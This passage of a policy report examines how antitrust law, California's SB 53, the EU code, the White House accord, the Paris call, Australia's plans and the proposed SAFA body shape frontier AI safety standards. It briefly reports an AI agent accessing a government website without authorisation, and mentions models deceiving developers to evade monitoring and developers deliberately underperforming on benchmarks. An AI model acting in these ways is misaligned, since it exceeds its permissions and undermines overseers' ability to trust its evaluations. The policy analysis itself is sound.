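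FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded within days. Speaking for himself, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could protect them from challengers. He called the combination "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to rules written by a few aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

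OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, suggested these talks were about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore disagree less about the law than it seems, since they were talking about different activities.

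Stanley Woodward, then in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, said on 17 September that the department was considering updating the cyber guidelines to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

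A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is much narrower. It would protect the sharing of information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. As described, it would make warnings safer to share but would not authorise a joint pause. The proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill.

The Justice Department issued AI guidance in December, but it did not settle what rival developers may agree on. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes the guidance as advice on companies' own use of AI and their compliance with existing law. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, although they had opened an inquiry in February 2026.

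### Illegal, or only inadvisable

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests. Developers' lawyers may still advise against some of this work.

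Suppose ten million customers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreement made the service 10% less valuable for six months. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. Even a 5% chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $18 million, before legal fees. Most of the agreement's benefit might go to people who are not customers, so a company could reject a lawful agreement on cost alone.

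After Amodei's proposal, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint relies largely on the companies' leaders publicly endorsing Amodei's ideas on the same day. The plaintiffs will need more than similar behaviour, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement.

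Official guidance would reduce this risk but not remove it. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still do so. Courts may find federal guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it, though they would have to follow an exemption passed by Congress.

### Whether the law favours codification

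A document that records what every member already does carries little legal risk, because it doesn't reduce customers' choices or take business from rivals. A more demanding document might delay a product or shut out a rival, so lawyers reviewing drafts will object to it more often. To that extent, competition law does favour writing down existing practice.

But many strict rules don't restrict anyone's sales, such as a requirement to publish an example question for each benchmark or state how long testing took. If a forum leaves such rules vague or optional, disagreement among its members is a better explanation than competition law.

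Competition law is a greater obstacle to binding rules than to recommendations. If a forum recommends six weeks of testing and each developer decides for itself whether to comply, the legal risk is low. Signed promises, inspections and penalties would make compliance more certain, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that rivals made an agreement, as Felstead observes about pauses.

Careful drafting can reduce the legal risk. Instead of setting a six-week delay before release, a forum could recommend that an independent evaluator repeat the biological tests first. One developer might finish in two weeks and another in eight, so they would still compete on speed. A court would have more reason to treat that recommendation as a quality standard than as an agreement to delay.

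Writing down what developers already do can also be illegal if they agree not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Developers that agreed not to test more thoroughly than their shared standard required would run a similar risk.

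## How governments turn industry practice into obligations

Legislation avoids most of the antitrust risk of a binding agreement between companies, because a developer that tests for six weeks to comply with a statute has made no agreement with its rivals. It also covers companies that never joined a forum. Governments can give legal force to what the industry already does. They can also threaten to legislate, which may persuade companies to promise more than they otherwise would. But a law that requires only what the industry agrees on can make a low standard permanent, and it gives developers a reason to keep that standard low.

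### What a law can take from the industry

The effect of a law that refers to industry practice depends largely on which practice it refers to. The five hypothetical developers, A to E, test their models for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 weeks respectively. Each would accept up to two extra weeks of testing if the others had to meet the same minimum.

| The law requires | Minimum | Who has to change | Testing added in total |
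|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever all five agree on | 4 weeks | A and B | 3 weeks |
| The best current practice | 8 weeks | A, B, C and D | 17 weeks |
| A level that an agency chooses, such as 10 weeks | 10 weeks | All five | 27 weeks |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that developers will agree to the same text whether or not it is legally binding. A might accept 4 weeks as guidance that it could ignore when a launch was urgent. If A could be fined for falling short, it might refuse anything above the 2 weeks it already does, and the law would then enforce a minimum that changes nothing. A could also block every later revision.

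A different weakness of a law based on the best current practice is that it can discourage improvement. Whenever one developer improves, the others have to follow. E may like that, since it burdens E's rivals more than E, but the five companies together would save money if nobody improved, so they have a reason to agree not to. The German carmakers fined over diesel exhaust had reached that kind of understanding. E could also keep a better method to itself.

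An agency can require more testing than any company does, but it has to know whether, for example, ten weeks of testing would find dangers that eight weeks would miss. Developers have most of the evidence on that.

### California: companies must keep their own promises

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A successor bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that with SB 53 the bill's sponsor stepped back from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting.

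SB 53 openly builds on existing practice. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. The legislature therefore aimed mainly to bring other companies up to the existing practice, by requiring those without a framework to write one and preventing the rest from abandoning theirs.

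The central duty, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is for "large frontier developers" to write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. These developers have trained or begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how they approach ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

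That phrase gives a forum's guidance a place in the law but little force. A developer must describe its approach to industry best practices, but the act sets no minimum standard for that approach. It also does not treat a company that follows a forum's guidance as automatically compliant. In its reports on new models, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices on disclosure.

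The developer decides what is adequate, and the state can hold it to that decision. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 did not do.

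Holding companies to their own frameworks also penalises precision. Suppose one company's framework promises six weeks of biological testing before each release, and another's promises "appropriate" testing. The first company plainly breaks its framework if it stops after five weeks, but if the second stops after one, the attorney general has to prove that one week was inappropriate. The first company therefore has a legal incentive to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

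The act makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. But the act doesn't limit how far a developer may lower its standards. A developer could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and cite its competitors' conduct as the justification.

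Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow federal rules or guidance on reporting incidents in place of the state's, but only if they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's requirements. If the federal rules later fall below that level, the office must withdraw its approval. A legislature could put the same condition on industry guidance, accepting a forum's text only if it met a level fixed in law.

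### Who would set a minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to them. The advocacy group suggests these standards could draw on best practices from industry commitments, including minimum safety measures. Developers would still supply much of the content, but they could not veto the minimum. SB 53's annual reviews concern which models and companies the act covers, not how well the companies must test.

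The group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in 2025. That bill would have required "reasonable" safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under wording like this, a court would ultimately decide what is reasonable. A company could cite a forum's guidance as evidence, and the state could reply that the whole industry was careless.

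Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what developers will have to do. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Other legislators have proposed letting private bodies decide. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers whose models passed would have received some protection in lawsuits. The certifier would have decided what was adequate, so following a forum's guidance would have been enough if the certifier had adopted that guidance as its test. If developers could choose among several certifiers, they might pick the most lenient, as in Lerner and Tirole's model of standards bodies. A related bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conduct rules.

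State laws may also give way to federal policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and his administration intended to work with Congress on uniform standards that would replace those laws (Mayer Brown, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but by its own terms, the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could set a weak national standard and bar states from requiring more.

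### Europe: at least the state of the art

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies to very few companies. The drafters wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

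Companies that sign the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. They also recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something "less advanced". The contrast between these terms suggests a standard based on the best available methods rather than on what most companies do. In the earlier notation, $s$ would be close to $\max_i p_i$, or above it if outside researchers had found a better method than any developer used.

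This standard can rise without a new industry vote. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident involving a similar model can be such a ground, so one company's accident may oblige another to review its safeguards. The sharing agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members has no published duty of this kind.

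The code also requires a changelog explaining how and why a company has updated its framework. The company doesn't have to publish the log, but regulators see it.

A developer first judges what is state of the art, and the European AI Office then assesses whether the developer has complied with the AI Act. Even full adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a forum's guidance can influence the AI Office's assessment but not settle it. For example, if a forum documented a better way to test for biological uplift, the AI Office could ask a signatory why it still used a weaker one. The code also lets a company use a different method if it can demonstrate equal or better safety with greater efficiency.

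The European approach still leaves developers much discretion. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the text repeatedly uses the word "appropriate". Because the field has so few companies, the AI Office may also struggle to identify the state of the art unless developers disclose it. The drafters urged the office to keep adding guidance as the technology changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations outside Europe.

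### One developer under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough for SB 53 to apply and well above the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The developer has signed the EU code and follows the Frontier Model Forum's published guidance, which recommends third-party evaluators "where appropriate" and "sufficient time" for assessments but sets no minimum for either. It decides that one week of automated biology tests by its own staff is sufficient and that outside testing is not appropriate.

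| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| One week of in-house tests | Allowed if the company's own framework allows it | Allowed only if the company can defend it as state of the art, or conclusively rule out the risk with less |
| No outside evaluator | Allowed, but the company must report how far outsiders were involved | Generally not allowed |
| What the company must disclose | A public framework and summaries of its risk assessments and their results | Its full framework, unredacted, to the AI Office within five business days |
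| Who can object | The attorney general, if the company breaks its own framework or misreports | The AI Office, if the measures are inadequate |
| Effect of having followed the forum | Large, because the company can copy the same loose wording into its framework | Small, because the guidance is not the test |

The entry on outside evaluators in Europe relies on *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki that summarises an appendix to the code. The summary also lists human uplift studies among the state-of-the-art methods, so the AI Office could ask why this developer ran only automated tests.

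In California, the developer would have to publish results it might prefer to keep private and admit that no outsider had tested the model. Journalists and customers could then criticise it, but the attorney general could not fine it merely for testing too little. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* similarly contrasts Europe's duties to manage risk with California's duty to publish a framework.

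Suppose the forum revises its guidance to recommend at least four weeks of testing and one independent evaluator. If the developer copies this into its Californian framework, it becomes legally bound to do both. If it then stops testing after three weeks, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for that violation, equal to 0.05% of its revenue. A company that expects to gain more than that by launching early might accept the fine, although it would also face bad publicity.

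The developer doesn't have to copy the new guidance, however. It could explain in its framework that it considers the forum's advice case by case. The forum's members know this when they draft, which should make a numerical minimum somewhat easier to accept. But they also know that the attorney general could enforce the minimum against any member that adopted it. In Europe, the revision would instead be evidence that leading developers consider four weeks and an outside test feasible, which would make one week harder to defend.

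### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside party to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

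The accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord includes no penalties and no supervising agency, and that it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, how independent auditors must be and what they must test. Companies don't have to publish the audits. The accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

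On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

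The dates make part of the accord easier to check, because by January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the companies set the minimum themselves. The statement, as CNA reported it, sets no common level and doesn't require any agency to approve one, so six companies could each adopt a different minimum and all meet the deadline. A company could also write down its present controls as its minimum.

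Hiring an external auditor would be a change for any signatory that had none, though a smaller one for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already pledged to bring in embedded evaluators. The accord could also gain some legal force through California. If a company writes its new internal standards into the framework it publishes under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise it for breaking them. A company can avoid this by keeping those standards out of the framework.

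It is hard to tell whether the threat of law produced the accord. It followed a summer of incidents and growing calls for regulation, and its text suggests that the government might step in, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." But the president presented the accord as "self-policing", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a lighter approach than his June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of AI models before release. The administration had also opposed strict state laws for the previous year. Companies that expect little regulation from Washington have little reason to offer much to prevent it, so the models of self-regulation would predict the accord's modest terms.

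### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil-society groups, including SaferAI, among the signatories. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, as BetaKit reported.

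The most detailed account of the commitments is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French government statement. Developers promised to:

- publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- set up ways to shut the models down;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

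Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to build a common framework for evaluations. They would publish non-sensitive results in standardised formats and collect them in a public repository.

The repository could make the biggest difference. If every signatory used one format, readers could see, for example, that one company had tested a model for two weeks and another company for six, and whether either figure had changed since last year. Its usefulness would depend largely on who decides which results are too sensitive to publish.

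Governments and researchers would help write the evaluation framework, so developers would not control the text alone. But the signatories have not yet shown how they will settle disagreements, and if they decide by consensus, the least willing of them may again determine how strict the standard is. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French statement gave no timetable and no penalties. Governments did promise secure channels for whistleblowers, which may matter more than they seem to, since employees' reports finally led regulators to shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

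### Australia's plan for a regulator

A day after the Paris call, Australia's government said it would legislate. In June an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian health-statistics website without authorisation, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded with a plan for a safety regulator and financial penalties, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

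The proposed rules would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, whether or not it belongs to a forum. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluations, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety frameworks, and responding to updated standards and rules. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

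The clearest difference between the plan and Californian law is which incidents they cover. The Australian government wants to be told about "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Under California's SB 53, an incident that causes no injury or catastrophic harm counts as critical only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one in June might therefore be reportable under the Australian plan but not under SB 53.

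A duty to report can also make developers less candid, as the Frontier Model Forum has argued. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting how the government could use information that developers volunteer about incidents. The government accepted a separate review's recommendation to explore such protections, but its announcement of the new duties didn't include them.

When Australia announced the plan, it had not published a draft law, defined a frontier developer, set the penalties or chosen a starting date. It also had not decided what an independent evaluation must involve, which will determine how much the regulator can demand. If the law sets minimum access and testing time, or lets the regulator set them, developers will have to meet a standard they did not choose. If it refers instead to accepted industry practice, the regulator will be enforcing whatever developers have agreed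 among themselves, which will be very little if their forum has never set a minimum.

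## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could set minimum standards, which the Frontier Model Forum has never done. OpenAI has said on the record that it is working with the other two on a standards body. The name, tasks, possible leaders and planned launch by early 2027 come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. As of 4 December 2026, there appeared to be no company statement or established news report that SAFA had launched.

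### From a federal plan to a private one

The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. It called on the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Developers would give it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

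The body would design its first tests with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would cover any model with high enough benchmark scores, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

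According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. So all three had publicly asked for more government involvement than SAFA would have.

The Trump administration seemed interested at first. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-like plan developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New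 AI Regulator Stalls*.

Politico reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call to President Trump in the week of 17 August, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin describes two options that remained in early September, both of which industry would run: a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

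Trump had already dropped a weaker plan in May, an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release. The draft said that it did not make approval mandatory. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, feared officials might later make the voluntary review compulsory, a step that Hassabis's proposal openly included. Press accounts also attributed Trump's decision to calls from Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, but Musk and Meta denied influencing it.

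| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a federally overseen body | His own text |
| Late August | The draft executive order stalls | Unnamed sources |
| 13 September | News emerges that the three companies have discussed a standards body | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September | OpenAI says it is working on one with Anthropic and Google | OpenAI's statement |
| 24 September | SAFA's name, tasks and target date appear in the press | Unnamed sources |

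The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies' talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September about slowing down. The White House had told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. That condition gives opponents some leverage, because if "the industry" includes Meta and Nvidia, either can keep the government out by continuing to disagree.

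Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind, though, and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Google's commitment to SAFA may therefore depend on people who did not propose it.

### What SAFA would do

A detailed summary of the September report comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site. It lists four tasks:

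- support outside organisations that test models before release, and set standards for that testing;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors and certify those who meet them.

This goes further than the Frontier Model Forum, which certifies nobody.

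The incidents of 2026 suggest that a reporting rule would need two time limits, one for reporting incidents and one for finding them. OpenAI waited from June until September to tell Australia that one of its agents had entered a government website. A deadline of, say, three days after discovery would have prevented most of that delay. It would not have helped with Anthropic's test accidents, which began in April but which the company did not notice until July. To address those, SAFA would also have to require developers to inspect their test records within a fixed time. A rule with both requirements would probably make every founder do more than it did before the summer.

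SAFA's rules for auditors could be an early sign of how demanding it intends to be. Anthropic, one of SAFA's founders, chose Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and the two companies also have a business relationship. Anthropic would have to change this arrangement if SAFA barred auditors from having other significant business with the developers they examine, but could keep it if SAFA required only technical competence and a promise to be objective.

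SAFA may also start too late to influence its founders' first choice of auditors. All three founders have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors by 31 December. If SAFA starts in early 2027, they will already have picked their auditors, and strict qualifications might disqualify some of those auditors.

### What the planners have left open

The working group is debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Its own tests would reveal things that a developer might not tell it. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests on a set of published prompts but only 70% on a secret set, the developer has probably trained it on something close to the published prompts, and the secret set is a better guide to how the model will respond to an attacker. But testing requires expensive computing power and specialists, and each founder would have to let a body funded by its rivals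 examine its unreleased models.

The time allowed for testing matters as much as who does it. Hassabis's 30 days contain about 20 to 22 working days, roughly the minimum recommended by AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. But Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which is a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release.

SAFA would also have to divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small US government office that now tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group think the office lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) supports this view. It reports that the office, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of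 its British counterpart's budget. The office has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

The government could run the tests that need classified knowledge of weapons and leave the rest to SAFA. Hassabis's proposal gave federal agencies and the national laboratories a similar role. But if the government office found a model dangerous and kept the result confidential, SAFA might approve the same model without knowing about that result. The two bodies would need an agreement to share results and a rule for what happens when they disagree.

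Membership is undecided too. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to join the first round of evaluations, according to 李, but SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models met the definition of "frontier", which SAFA would write. If the founders' models scored 85, 88 and 90 on its benchmarks and Meta's scored 78, a threshold of 80 would let Meta release without review, while a threshold of 75 would put it under rules that its rivals wrote. A developer could also make its model do badly on the benchmarks to stay below the threshold, so SAFA would need to check how hard the developer had tried to score well.

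Even a company above the threshold could refuse. The reports do not explain how a private body would impose its standards on companies that never joined, and Stan noted that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers.

### How the plan compares with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Its own tests and outside auditors | Certified auditors; own testing undecided |
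| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Cost of exit | Loss of the right to deal with the public | Eventually, loss of the US market | None reported |
| Voting rule | The SEC can reject or change its rules | Not stated | Not reported |
| Leadership | Outsiders gained at least half the board seats at its predecessor in the 1990s | A majority-independent board | Outsiders considered for top posts; board not reported |
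| Government backstop | Supervision by the SEC | Federal oversight | No government oversight at the start |

The largest omissions are a government supervisor and a law requiring companies to join. Without them, SAFA would have little power over Google. There are also smaller gaps. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA also licenses people who work in the industry, monitors markets daily and resolves disputes. The reports on SAFA mention licences for auditors but not for developers' staff, and describe no regular monitoring once a model is on sale.

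Inspection is the most promising part of the reported plan. Certified auditors with enough access could check whether a developer had done the tests it described, which the Frontier Model Forum has no public power to do. In the chemical industry, however, auditors who certified management systems made no measurable difference to emissions, so SAFA's auditors would need to examine the tests themselves and repeat some of them.

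SAFA would probably have more power over auditors than over developers. An auditor that passed careless work could lose its certificate and its clients, so it would have a reason to be thorough. But if auditors believed the founders controlled certification, they might worry more about offending a founder such as Google than about missing a danger.

**Sanctions** against developers could begin with publishing the names of those that failed an audit. Expulsion would be harder because, if the three founders shared the costs equally, SAFA would lose a third of its income by expelling one of them. It could reduce this problem by collecting several years' fees in advance and keeping them when a member leaves. If the members jointly refused to do business with a violator, they would run a serious antitrust risk.

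A founder also seems to have little to lose by leaving. It would attract bad publicity, but it could blame the rules and join a friendlier scheme. Several alternatives already exist. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, which the company backs, as an effort to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. A separate committee is writing a framework for managing frontier risks and has invited academics and civil society to take part, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A founder would have more to lose by leaving if large customers or insurers required SAFA's approval specifically.

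**The voting rule** is unknown. Having only three founders should make it easier to agree on demanding requirements, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had much closer safety grades in the summer of 2026 than a group that included xAI would have had. A unanimity rule would still let any one of them block a requirement. If the board had the independent majority that Hassabis wanted, its outside members could outvote all three companies.

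Most of the candidates to lead the authority come from outside the three companies. Reported candidates for chief executive include Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a list for chair. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, in Bengali, says the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 reports that some people on the lists had not been formally approached.

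SAFA's independence depends more on who can dismiss its chief executive and who sets its budget than on who advises it. If the founders can do both, the chief executive will find it hard to fail one of their models. Two possible scientific advisers are well known and have relevant expertise, but they also have potential conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes heads METR, an evaluator that might want SAFA's certification. Paul Christiano advises the government's testing office and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. SAFA could have them stand aside from decisions that affect their own organisations.

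The US federal government is a weak backstop for SAFA. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to* (2026) reported that investors and AI founders in San Francisco were celebrating the administration's hands-off approach in October. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits that month, but MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package. European regulators, California's attorney general and Australia's planned regulator can still put pressure on SAFA's founders, which gives the founders some reason to make it credible, though none of these authorities supervises it.

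### The case for SAFA and the case against

Hassabis argues that developers are in an intense race and that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them. A technical body could update its tests every few months, faster than a legislature could. Axios reported that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June, and that the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". Agreed tests could make such decisions more predictable for companies and safer for everyone else.

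OpenAI favors common criteria because they make evidence about one model easier to reuse and compare. These arguments support shared tests but not company control of them, and Hassabis originally wanted federal oversight. The argument for starting without it is that the government was not ready and the companies could at least begin. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the federal government later.

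Meta's objections are only partly documented. Zuckerberg's reported call concerned a national regulator, so his view of a private body is unclear. 李 names him and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as open opponents of the earlier public-private plan. Huang has also called dire predictions about AI irresponsible and unscientific.

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will have little say in its rules. Hassabis had proposed giving these developers representatives on the board, but the September reports do not mention any. An audit would also take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of Google's, though SAFA could charge fees in proportion to revenue.

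Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Consistent with this, Cohere later joined an agreement that governments helped write. In November, as part of the Paris call, it joined OpenAI and Anthropic in promising to develop and follow common technical standards, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported.

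Foreign developers may also object. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why they would submit to American approval, and found only one incentive in Hassabis's proposal, access to the US market. SAFA can't offer or withhold that access, so it has even less to persuade them with.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes letting companies define safety on their own terms. Under ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a regulator would set the standards and could never lower them. SAFA's founders could adopt the ban on lowering standards without waiting for a law. It would stop them from relaxing requirements when competition increased, but they might also set lower requirements at the start, knowing they could never reduce them.

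David Robinson, who recently left a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. At that pace, a 30-day review would take up much of the time between releases, and the founders would be under constant pressure to shorten it. Someone who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work was more sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the problem.

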